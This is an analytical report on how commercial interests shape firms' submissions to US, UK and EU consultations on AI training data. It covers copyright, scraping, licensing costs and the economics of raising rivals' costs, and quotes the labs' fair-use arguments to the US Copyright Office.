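# Commercial self-interest in submissions to AI data-policy consultations

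## What are AI data consultations, and who answers them?

In a consultation, a government body formally invites written views before it makes a decision. Anyone may answer, and each answer is called a submission, or a comment by US agencies. Between 2023 and 2025, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union held several consultations on how companies may collect and use material to build AI models, and how much they must disclose about it. This material includes a large part of the public web, along with books, news articles, photographs, music and computer code. Much of it is under copyright, and some contains information about identifiable people.

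The answers came from labs (companies that train general-purpose AI models), data vendors (companies that sell training data or data services), rights holders (people and companies that own copyright in the works) and thousands of private individuals. The decision would affect what most of the companies earn or have to pay.

### What a consultation obliges a government to do

US agencies have the firmest duty to consider comments when they write binding rules. Congress delegates much of its lawmaking to agencies, and, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Tran and colleagues summarise a study of 854 federal rules by Love, who found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came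 with no change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in law. By contrast, Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on the final rules.

None of the seven consultations in the table below proposed a binding rule, and their organisers made only weaker promises about how they would use the responses. The US Copyright Office, which registers works and studies copyright policy, said in its notice of inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), that the answers would inform a study and help it assess whether new laws or regulations were warranted. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, said in its *AI Accountability Policy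 Request for Comment* (2023) that it would rely on the comments to draft a report. The White House promised the least, saying in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) only that it would consider comments. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so officials could copy a firm's proposal into the plan without naming the firm.

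Sometimes a separate law or executive order requires the government to report back. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to consult on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to report to the president. The department's request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about six months after the report came out. In the UK, Parliament was debating a data bill while the government's copyright consultation was still open. The resulting Act required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on specified themes. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fulfils the second duty. Both the order and the Act required the government to report but did not decide the policy.

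The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was interpreting a law already in force. Its *Generative AI first call for evidence* presented that interpretation as "emerging thinking" and warned readers not to take the document as a sign that any particular practice was lawful. The ICO's final positions still matter a good deal to firms because it also enforces the law.

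The European consultation had the most direct legal consequence. The EU's AI Act already placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission consulted on a code of practice that would explain how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than a firm that proves compliance another way. A change to the code's wording could therefore affect a provider's costs fairly quickly.

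| Consultation | Dates | Question asked | Responses | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, AI accountability (US) | 13 April to 12 June 2023 | Which policies would support audits, assessments and certifications of AI systems? | Over 1,440 | Report, 27 March 2024 |
| Copyright Office, AI and copyright (US) | 30 August to 30 October 2023; replies to 6 December | Does AI, including training on copyrighted works, call for new laws or regulations? | Over 10,000 | Report in three parts: July 2024, January 2025, May 2025 (Part 3, on training, as a pre-publication version) |
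| ICO, generative AI series (UK) | 15 January to 18 September 2024, in five calls | How does data protection law apply to generative AI, including scraped training data? | 214 | Outcomes report, 12 December 2024 |
| NTIA, open-weight models (US) | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | What are the risks and benefits of widely available model weights, and what should policy be? | 332 | Report, 30 July 2024 |
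| European Commission, code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | 30 July to September 2024 | What should the code contain on transparency, copyright and risk? | 427, then 354 and 336 on two drafts | Code of practice, 10 July 2025 |
| UK government, copyright and AI | 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | Which of four options for copyright and AI training should the UK adopt? | 11,520 | Report, 18 March 2026 |
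| White House, AI Action Plan (US) | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | Which policy actions should have the highest priority? | 10,068 | *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 |

### Who answers

The totals in the table are a poor guide to how many firms took part. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports that about 1,250 comments came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry, including trade associations, accounted for 48% of that second group, or roughly 84 comments. Nonprofit advocates made up 37% and research organisations 15%. The ICO, by contrast, heard from 192 organisations and only 22 members of the public, with most responses coming from the creative industries, trade bodies, technology companies and law firms.

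The largest totals are also not comparable. Most of the UK's 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and the UK government noted that many repeated or built on campaigners' template letters. Officials counted and read each of these, but NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected responses for the White House, removed duplicates before publishing its 10,068. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European figure as 427, while the Commission's own page gives it as more than 430.

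Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on AI from 40 US dockets (the public files of a consultation) and filtered them for detailed documents. They set aside 10,452 as too short to hold much substance, about four-fifths of them from individuals, then dropped unreadable attachments and near-identical comments from mass campaigns. That left 2,664, or about 67 per docket. A lab with a policy team is therefore one of a few dozen detailed commenters in a typical docket, even when the docket receives thousands of comments.

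Written submissions are only part of what firms tell officials, though they are the easiest part for outsiders to quote and check. The Copyright Office held dozens of meetings and four listening sessions with nearly 90 participants. The ICO held roundtables, and the trade association techUK facilitated the one for technology firms. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes dedicated workshops between model providers and the experts drafting the code, in addition to plenary sessions open to nearly 1,000 participants.

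### Why regulators depend on the firms they may regulate

To decide whether labs could lawfully collect personal data from the web, the ICO needed to know whether they could build their models any other way. It wrote that its understanding was that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides, and that there was little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases would be enough. It then asked for views. The people best placed to answer worked for labs, which would face new limits if scraping proved unnecessary, or for companies with their own data to license.

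The UK government admitted to "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI development in the country, and it could not fully assess the effect of licensing deals because so little about them is public. Consultations are poorly suited to filling this gap. The National Science Foundation asked respondents to the White House request to leave out proprietary information, since their answers might go online. That is sensible for a public record, but it excludes the contract prices and internal test results that would settle many of the disputes.

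Tran and colleagues write that AI regulators rely heavily on technical expertise, which the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. They cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain from the volume of technical material they submit. More broadly, the term means gaining influence over a regulator by controlling the information it relies on. The ICO observed that submissions often combined evidence, such as an explanation of how a model works, with legal analysis and arguments about the effects on a particular group. Officials who need the evidence have to separate it from the rest.

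### The legal terms

Copyright and data protection law matter most for training data. Copyright protects an author's creative expression but not the facts it conveys. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Both can apply to the same web page, and the ICO noted that collecting personal data cannot be lawful if the scraping breaches other legislation, such as copyright.

Scraping is the large-scale, automated copying of web pages. For example, a program might visit every page of a recipe site and store the text in a database. Under copyright law, the ordinary way to use someone's work is to license it. A newspaper might sign a contract that lets a lab train on its archive for an annual fee.

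A data mining exception removes the need for that contract by letting people copy works for computational analysis without permission. Under a broad exception, a company could copy a million news articles to train a translation model without asking the publishers. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research, while Singapore's covers both commercial and non-commercial use. The EU has one exception for scientific research and a general one with an opt-out, which allows the use unless the rights holder objects. Under an opt-out, a photographer who doesn't want a lab to copy her pictures must object, and for online works in the EU her objection must be machine-readable. Under an opt-in rule, the lab would need her permission first.

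The US has no specific exception of this kind. Labs there rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use (including whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A lab that copied novels to train a chatbot might argue that a chatbot does something quite different from a novel. The novelists might reply that people now ask the chatbot for stories instead of buying books. By March 2026, according to the UK government, more than 70 copyright cases relevant to AI had reportedly begun in US courts, and it was still unsettled whether such training is fair use.

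Legitimate interests is a legal ground in data protection law, not copyright law, for using personal data without consent. The ICO considered it the only one of six grounds likely to be available for training on scraped data. To rely on it, a firm must show that its purpose is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned do not override it. A lab that scraped a health forum to train a chatbot would have to name a specific purpose, show that it could not achieve it without the scraping, and explain why the patients' privacy does not override that purpose.

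Training-data disclosure is a developer's account of what its model was trained on. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them.

### Where the data come from, and who earns money

Web crawling is perhaps the most common source of data for AI, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Labs supplement it with data licensed from publishers, data bought from brokers and synthetic data, which models generate. Labs scrape the web themselves or use data that others have scraped, some of which is free. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, among the public providers of data, alongside government census data. Web page authors earn nothing from a lab that gets their work this way.

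When labs do pay for data, the money often doesn't reach the people who made the material. Platforms and other aggregators bundle many people's work and collect the payments from labs. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 data deals, of which only six mention sharing revenue with contributors. Several of the deals are involved in litigation, and the paper infers that the parties made those under threat of court action rather than through ordinary commercial bargaining. The prices in those deals may therefore reflect legal risk as much as the value of the data.

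Data brokers assemble and resell datasets. Experian does this with consumer and financial data, and LexisNexis has released products for AI training, among other uses. Labs have not confirmed buying from brokers, though *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports several allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do.

Labs pay for more than raw text, because after a model has learned general patterns from billions of examples, they fine-tune it on narrower data. For ChatGPT, according to the UK government, labellers wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. The lab used the rankings to train a second model to score answers. Labelling firms charge for supplying these workers. One such firm, Mercor, connects labs with experts in particular fields. According to a September 2025 press report listed in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025),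 Mercor had annualised revenue of $450 million and was in talks for funding at a $10 billion valuation. Evaluation firms charge for testing models, a service that the audits and certifications in NTIA's first consultation would use.

Labs earn money from subscriptions to their own assistants and from fees for API access to their models. Some also release the weights of certain models for others to download. Other firms adapt a lab's model to one job, for example by fine-tuning it on case law for legal research or by connecting it to a company's records so that it can answer staff questions. Much of the UK's AI industry does this kind of work, often in very small companies. These firms may never scrape a web page themselves, but their products depend on someone having done so.

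A single company can earn money at several of these points. Google and Meta train AI models and also run platforms that hold large amounts of other people's writing, pictures and video. A rule that made scraping harder would restrict their model training but protect their platforms.

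## What would each kind of firm be expected to ask for?

Google and Meta would each gain in some ways and lose in others from a rule against scraping, so knowing that they are technology companies does little to predict what they will ask for. How a firm earns its money is a better guide. A prediction is only worth testing if it is made before anyone reads the submissions, because a reader who already knows what a company asked for can nearly always find some way it would profit.

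Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, assumed that firms mainly want to make money and that universities, unions and campaign groups mainly want other things. They predicted from this that firms would favour laxer rules, then checked 505 responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on what became the AI Act. On a scale from 1 to 5, firms rated the importance of mandatory requirements at 4.18, academic institutions at 4.54 and campaign groups at 4.72. The profit motive correctly predicted that firms would want laxer rules than average, but it was little help in predicting how strict the average would be, and even firms supported fairly demanding rules.

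Dividing respondents into business and everyone else is too coarse for training data, because companies are on both sides of the question. A newspaper group and an AI lab both want to make money, but the newspaper group does so by charging for material the lab would like to copy.

### What a rule does to each firm's income

An AI lab uses text and images as inputs and keeps more profit if they are cheap, so it would be expected to ask for free scraping, or for an opt-out if it must accept some limit. A rights holder sells the same material and cannot charge much for it if anyone may copy it, so it would be expected to ask for an opt-in rule and a requirement that labs pay.

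A company that sells licensed datasets has a similar interest even if it owns no copyright. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data*, free public datasets such as Common Crawl hold down prices in the private market, since buyers can compare a quote with the free version. The seller would gain if regulators restricted the free version. It would also gain from training-data disclosure requirements. Buyers cannot tell from a dataset alone whether the people in it consented or the copyright owners agreed, so a seller that can document their permission can charge more when its customers have to show where their data came from.

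Some vendors sell a service that a rule could make compulsory. For example, evaluation firms would gain customers if a regulator required independent tests before a lab could release a model. These firms would be expected to ask for such a rule, and for wording that prevented labs from doing the tests themselves.

Rights holders agree that labs should pay, but they have different interests in how. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, points out that large publishers and platforms can negotiate directly with labs, while independent journalists, artists and community forums usually cannot. He proposes a statutory licence, under which a public or collecting body would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee and pass the money to owners of all sizes. This would pay many small creators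 whom private deals leave out, but large publishers could no longer refuse access or sell it exclusively. *The Economics of AI Training Data* reports that buyers pay a premium for exclusive access. Large publishers would therefore be expected to want strong rights and private contracts, while a freelance photographer would do better under a collective scheme.

Firms also differ in how easily they can get consent. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled a general website that meets all of a reader's needs fairly well and a specialist site that does better on one topic. Both earn more from a reader whose data they can use. When the law requires consent, the reader faces a small, one-off inconvenience for each site that asks. If that inconvenience falls within a certain range, the reader will accept it for the general site but not for a specialist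 that is only somewhat better on a narrow topic. The specialist then has to do without the data, and may no longer earn enough to be worth starting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's full attention is worth £100 with data and £60 without, and that a specialist site covers 30% of it. The consent rule cuts the specialist site's revenue from £30 to £18. If that site costs £25 to set up, nobody sets it up, and the general site keeps the whole market.

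The paper is purely theoretical and its main example is advertising, so applying it to AI requires extrapolation. A lab that also runs a social network can ask its existing users for consent, while a lab that only scrapes has no contact with the people whose pages it copies. Opt-in would therefore burden both labs, but the second far more. *Balancing act*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), likewise concludes that privacy rules can cost smaller firms more and may benefit incumbents. However, the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can get enough data from open or commercial sources. If so, owning a platform is worth less than the model implies.

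### Why a large lab might accept a costly rule

So far each firm has wanted whatever lowers its costs or raises its sales. But Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a large firm can also profit from something that raises its own costs, if it raises its smaller competitors' costs by more. The competitors then sell less, the market price rises, and the large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It does not have to drive anyone out of the market, or lose money first as it would in a price war. Their examples include product standards and other government regulations.

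They also derived how lopsided the cost has to be. Let m be the large firm's market share, e the responsiveness of customers to price and s the responsiveness of the smaller firms' output to price. The large firm gains if

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in its own average cost) > 1 + e ÷ (s × (1 − m))

For a firm with half the market and both kinds of responsiveness equal to 1, the right-hand side is 3, so the rule must raise rivals' costs by more than three times as much as the firm's own. If customers hardly react to price (e = 0.25), the threshold falls to 1.5 times. It is above 1 whenever customers react at all. A royalty set at the same percentage of every developer's revenue raises everybody's costs by about the same amount, so it gives a large lab no reason of this kind to support it.

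A flat cost, by contrast, takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a disclosure rule cost every developer £50m a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a lab with revenue of £5bn and 200% for a start-up with revenue of £25m. The start-up would close or never find an investor. The lab would dislike the rule but could pay, and it might end up better off because it would face less competition.

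The lab may also end up worse off. The £50m cost does not depend on how many customers a firm has, so it does not change what the start-up would charge for one more subscription. If the start-up found the money, the lab would face the same competition as before and be £50m poorer. Even if the start-up closed and all its customers moved to the lab, the lab would take in only £25m. The rule can be profitable for the lab if it removes many such firms, or one that would have grown large. Suppose twenty start-ups close and the lab picks up £200m of their £500m in sales. At a 40% profit margin, the lab earns £80m, or £30m after the cost of the rule. At a 20% margin, it earns £40m and loses £10m overall.

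Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, worked out the general case and found that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even when it falls equally on every firm. In a made-up example that fits their model, one firm alone in a market would earn £144m before fixed costs, two firms would earn £64m each, and three would earn £36m each. With fixed costs of £40m per firm, the market supports two firms, each making £24m. If one of them persuades the regulator to adopt a rule that raises each firm's fixed costs to £64m, two firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves and the survivor makes £80m. In the model, the firm that leaves is the one that did not lobby, since no firm would lobby for a cost that would drive it out.

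Hviid and Olczak write that compliance costs are typically fixed. They warn officials who run consultations that a firm may appear to argue against its own interest because it expects the rule to leave it with fewer competitors.

Several writers think this is already happening with training data. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, suggest that OpenAI, Amazon and other large firms pay for content they might have used free under fair use because the payments raise rivals' costs. García, in the same series of essays for the competition website ProMarket, notes that a start-up cannot bid for a deal like OpenAI's reported $250 million, five-year agreement with News Corp. The digital rights group EFF makes the same argument about compulsory licences and about A.B. 412, a Californian bill on training-data disclosure that it calls a gift to Big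 Tech. *The Startup Struggle with AI Transparency Laws*, by the start-up lobbying group Engine, says that the cost of complying with such rules could force some start-ups to close.

ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) calls this explanation intuitive but rejects it on the evidence. It works only if start-ups have to follow the precedent. If they can train on unlicensed material without anyone suing them, the large lab's licence doesn't hold them back. Lemley and Noti-Victor concede in their longer article that it is hard to separate good-faith settlements from anticompetitive ones. A lab might buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit, or to get a cleaner copy of the archive than it could scrape.

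The theory can also explain both why a lab opposes licensing and why a lab supports it, so without limits on its use, no submission could count against it. This report therefore predicts that every lab will oppose a duty to pay. A lab that supports one counts against the simple theory. It counts as evidence for raising rivals' costs only if the lab already has licences, the cost is mostly fixed, and smaller developers oppose the same rule.

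### The predictions

| Type of firm | Scraping | Consent | Licensing | Training-data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with its own platform data | **No definite prediction** | Opt-out, with less hostility to opt-in than other labs | Against a duty to pay | Short summary only |
| Lab without platform data | For free scraping | Opt-out at most | Against a duty to pay | Short summary only |
| Open-weight lab | For free scraping | Opt-out at most | Against a duty to pay, above all if fees depend on use | **No definite prediction** |
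| Rights holder | Against scraping without permission | Opt-in | For a duty to pay; large owners prefer private contracts, small ones a collective scheme | Detailed list of works |
| Licensed-data seller | Against scraping without permission | Opt-in for copyrighted works; **no definite prediction** for personal data | For a duty to pay, at privately agreed prices | For disclosing sources, against disclosing contract terms |
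| Scraping vendor | For free scraping | Opt-out at most | Against a duty to pay | **No definite prediction** |
| Labelling or evaluation firm | **No definite prediction** | **No definite prediction** | **No definite prediction** | For disclosure that outside firms check |

Labs would be expected to resist detailed disclosure because a list of their data sources helps competitors copy their methods and helps rights holders sue. Rights holders want the list because they cannot sue or demand payment for copying they don't know about.

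Where the table has no definite prediction, the firm's interests conflict. A lab with a platform might ask for a data mining exception in copyright law and, in the same submission, for the right to enforce its terms of service against scrapers. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, fought a data analytics company that scraped its public profiles. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) discusses the dispute.

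An open-weight lab advertises its openness, so publishing its sources would fit its marketing but also give evidence to anyone considering a lawsuit. Its opposition to usage-based fees is more predictable, because people run its models on their own computers, where the lab can't count or charge them. A scraping vendor might sell its clients the records they need to comply with a disclosure rule, or the rule might make its name public and lead to a lawsuit against it. Opt-in rules for personal data would burden a licensed-data seller's free competitors, but also its own collection, especially if it resells data from brokers.

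Tighter rules on scraping could bring labelling firms more business if labs commission more new material from experts, or less if labs train fewer models. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

Some of these predictions, such as publishers wanting to be paid, are so obvious that confirming them is only weak evidence for the theory. The riskier predictions are that sellers of licensed data will oppose a statutory licence, that platform owners will object to opt-in less than other labs, and that large and small rights holders will disagree about collective licensing. A lab that asked for opt-in, or a publisher that asked for a data mining exception, would clearly contradict the theory.

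Many companies belong in two rows. García mentions Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, a labelling firm, and xAI's purchase of Twitter, which gave an AI lab its own platform. Getty Images sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion and shortly afterwards launched its own generator, trained on its own pictures, so it is a rights holder, a data seller and a competitor of the company it is suing. It is safer to predict only what a company's businesses would all ask for. Getty is still easy to predict, because its generator needs no scraping and all three businesses gain if rivals have to pay for training data.

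### Other reasons to take the same position

A firm might file the submission the table predicts for reasons that have little to do with money. People who think computational copying harms nobody are more likely to start a lab, and people who think it is theft are more likely to run a writers' guild. Legal scholars disagree too, and *Market Design for AI* (2026) lists some who want strong rights so that people keep creating good work, and others who consider unlicensed training fair use and essential to innovation.

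People can also support the same rule for different reasons, some out of conviction and others for profit. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle's 1983 essay, takes its name from laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on principle, and bootleggers liked them because they could sell more illegal drink. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. A novelist who objects to scraping and a company that sells licensed archives could likewise send a regulator much the same submission.

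Cases where belief and self-interest conflict help to separate the two. A lab that sincerely believes anyone may learn from public material should let competitors learn from its own. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* describes AI companies' attempts to forbid competitive uses of their systems, and these attempts fit self-interest better than principle.

Another test is to compare firms in the same business. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied submissions to the White House and found that industry's largely lacked safety advocacy, with Anthropic a notable exception. OpenAI sells much the same kind of product as Anthropic, so the business model does not easily explain the difference. Anthropic's beliefs might explain it, and so might a commercial decision to be known as the careful lab.

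National law and legal training also affect what a firm asks for. A US lawyer starts from fair use. In the UK, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), developers probably cannot legally copy protected works for training without a licence from each owner or a suitable exemption. A lab that wanted free data would therefore ask the US government to leave the law alone and the UK government to change it. Both requests serve the same interest, so the difference between them is not evidence of a difference in national culture.

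A better test is to compare firms of the same type from different countries that answered the same consultation. If legal culture matters more than business model, a British lab should argue more like a British publisher than like an American lab. Tallberg and colleagues found relatively modest differences between European countries in how strict organisations wanted the rules to be, but a wider gap between firms and other groups in countries with stronger AI industries. This suggests that a country's economy, as well as its law, affects the positions organisations take. The study covered AI regulation in general and only organisations with a base in the EU, so it is weak evidence on how British and American firms differ over copyright.

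Litigation is probably the hardest alternative to rule out. A lab that rights holders are suing for unlicensed copying would struggle to tell an agency that developers need licences, because the plaintiffs would quote it in court. Even saying that licences are easy to buy would be risky, since one of the four fair use factors concerns harm to the market for the original. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) compares the fair use rulings. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a start-up that had trained a competing tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The trial court rejected fair use and counted the emerging market in AI training licences as part of the harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, the trial court upheld fair use, and the plaintiffs had not shown that a licensing market existed.

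A lab in court has a legal reason to say that licensing at the necessary scale is impossible, while a publisher in court has a legal reason to say that it works well. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, reports that content industry representatives cite existing deals as proof that licensing works, but he argues that only large, concentrated rights holders can make such deals. Labs have been less careful in their contracts than they would need to be in submissions. Lemley and Noti-Victor observe that generative AI companies face more than two dozen suits and keep signing licences that may undermine their own defence.

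It is hard to tell whether litigation or business model explains a lab's submission, because rights holders sue labs over the same copying that the labs' business depends on, and so both nearly always give a lab reason to ask for the same things. Timing can help, if a lab's position hardened after a suit began. So can topics the lawsuits don't touch, such as audits, on which a defendant has less reason to be guarded. Comparing rights holders is more useful. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how some media companies have signed licences with labs and others have sued them. These are similar businesses in different legal positions, so if their submissions differ, litigation is a likely cause.

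A self-interested claim can still be true, so how far a regulator should discount it is a separate question from whether it is correct. In EFF's account of the Thomson Reuters case, Westlaw refused a licence to a tiny rival, sued it and put it out of business. The trial court still agreed with Thomson Reuters about fair use. Meta, which had an equally obvious interest in free books, also won on fair use.

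Peukert is a useful case because he discloses his interests. Two collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent him as a rights holder, and the statutory licence he proposes would pay out money through bodies of that kind. Google is among the organisations that have supported his research with money or data. He argues that licensing imposes fixed costs that small developers cannot bear. Whether he is right depends on what licences cost those developers, and a regulator could ask to see the contracts.

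## What did firms tell US officials about training on copyrighted works?

In 2023, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and Google all told the US Copyright Office that fair use covers training on copyrighted works without permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). All six were defendants in copyright suits, according to *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI*, a column in Communications of the ACM by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who had also filed a comment and was president of an authors' group that supported the fair use defence. The labs' submissions to the inquiry, which drew 10,371 comments, are the fullest public account of what they think licences would cost, because few labs publish their licensing contracts.

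A regulator learns very little from six defendants agreeing that they had done nothing unlawful. The factual claims they submitted in support of that position are more useful, because later events have tested several of them.

### What a model takes from a book

According to Microsoft (2023), a training program cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and hides some of them. The model predicts the hidden tokens, and the program adjusts the model's weights based on how accurate the predictions were. After enough rounds, the weights reflect patterns across the whole dataset. Microsoft wrote that the model stores those patterns and not the text.

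Anthropic (2023) argued that the lab's copy is only an intermediate step towards facts about language, which nobody owns. It relied on rulings that let Google scan whole books to build a search tool and let other companies copy games console software to make compatible products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) made a similar argument.

The firms' arguments depend on models rarely reproducing their training text. As evidence, a16z cited a paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues for a memorisation rate of roughly 1% in models trained on data without duplicates. Even 1% of a billion pages is ten million pages, and the same paper reported that memorisation was more common than researchers had believed and would probably get worse as models grew, unless developers acted to prevent it. Microsoft pointed out that GPT-4 could write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely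 many prime numbers, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. This shows that a model can apply what it has learned to something new, but the same model could still have memorised other text.

The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) describe much the same process but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that training records which words an author chose and in what order, and that copyright protects those choices. They also reject Microsoft's comparison of training to human learning, because a lab copies the book and a human reader does not.

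Copyright Alliance (2023), a lobbying group for copyright owners, objected that the labs' analysis stopped at training. It argued that, under a 2023 Supreme Court decision about an Andy Warhol portrait, courts should consider the ultimate purpose of a use. It said Google's search tool pointed readers to the books, whereas a chatbot can write something that competes with them. It added that in the console cases, the companies that did the copying could not get a licence, and their copying opened a market to competitors.

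The two sides agree on most of the engineering but disagree on whether to judge the copying by what the model learns or by what people later use it to produce, which is a question for courts. Whether generated work takes sales from the originals is a factual question. Anthropic said that training Claude did not prevent the sale of the original works, but gave no sales figures. It conceded that "short-term economic disruption" was possible, and said policymakers should deal with it outside copyright law. Samuelson concluded that the comments did not give the Office enough information to decide the fair use question.

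Individual artists wrote about losing their own work. KTVZ's *‘Please regulate AI:’ Artists push for U.S. copyright reforms* reported that music publishers, author groups and news organisations shared the artists' concerns, and that Universal Music Group had called the way developers train AI "ravenous and poorly controlled". Copyright Alliance (2023) said it represented the copyright interests of more than two million individual creators. Creators did not all agree, however. Samuelson describes a submission in which a group of artists who use generative AI in their work warned against reading copyright too broadly.

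### What licences would cost

According to The Decoder, Meta argued that no market could ever develop that would let labs license all the data they need, and that deals with individual owners would cover only a "minuscule fraction" of it. Meta also argued, in a passage that Downes.ca reproduces, that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small" because no single work matters much to the model.

a16z, on the other hand, warned that royalties could cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". It compared the task with the US licensing system for music, which covers about 25 million works and already struggles to send royalties to the right people. Training data would involve billions of works.

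Royalties can be tiny for each owner and still add up to an enormous bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains on five billion web pages. At one cent a page it would owe $50 million, and nobody would receive enough to notice. At $10 a page it would owe $50 billion. a16z's figure assumes that every owner gets more than a negligible sum. Anthropic said it would be difficult to set a rate that was meaningful to creators without making model development uneconomical.

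The argument holds only if labs need billions of works and most of those works are worth about the same very small amount. The Copyright Alliance disputed the first condition, saying that some successful developers do not scrape indiscriminately and that wanting to train on everything does not make it necessary. The publishers answered the second by pointing to royalty systems that already pay for music, literature and news online. They also noted that investors were reportedly valuing OpenAI at $86 billion.

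Publishers and AI labs were estimating the cost of licensing different works. A publisher knows which books it sells and can sign a contract for them. The owner of a ten-year-old restaurant review is often hard to identify, and finding the reviewer would cost far more than the royalty. The labs could therefore be right about the open web even if they are wrong about books.

a16z, Anthropic and Microsoft all predicted that a duty to license would leave AI development to a few rich companies. a16z said openly that it invests in the start-ups that would suffer. Microsoft is one of the rich companies, so on this argument the duty would have protected it, and it opposed the duty anyway. That is what the simple theory predicts, and it is evidence against the idea that Microsoft wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Anthropic added a safety argument, which was that only the best-resourced firms would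 be able to study the safety and inner workings of the largest models.

Some large copyright owners sided with the labs, or at least didn't oppose them outright. Microsoft told the Office that it had been a rights holder for nearly fifty years and owned games, books and films. The Business Software Alliance, which usually agrees with copyright owners, also supported fair use. The Motion Picture Association rejected both the view that all training infringes and the view that all of it is fair. Samuelson suggests that its members may want to make films with AI tools.

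### Opt-outs, disclosure and who is liable for copies

The labs made more concessions on opt-outs than on payment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stability AI and Hugging Face all accepted that they should respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google pointed to their own opt-out systems, which extend robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

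An opt-out of this kind protects an author only if it covers the copies that labs use, and a novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a site that has posted a pirated copy of the novel. Each company's system also applied only to its own models, so a website owner had to object to each developer separately. Anthropic said that it had trained its then-current version of Claude on data collected before early 2023, so an author who objected that autumn was too late to affect that version. Copyright owners generally asked the Office to reject any rule that required them to opt out.

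Microsoft added the condition that opt-outs should not discriminate between AI developers. A publisher that sold access to OpenAI and blocked everyone else would violate this condition. It would make exclusive deals harder, which would benefit labs that had not signed one.

Copyright owners wanted firms to disclose records detailed enough for owners to find their own works. The publishers argued that this would not be a burden because technology companies already keep extensive records for privacy law. They quoted Meta as saying that disclosure would reveal valuable information to "our foreign rivals". Anthropic said that a summary of copyrighted training material, which the EU was then considering, would be difficult if not impossible to produce. Samuelson and two colleagues told the Office that researchers often know only that a text came from a certain web address at a certain time. That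 is plausible for scraped pages, but less so for a collection of books, since each has a title and an author.

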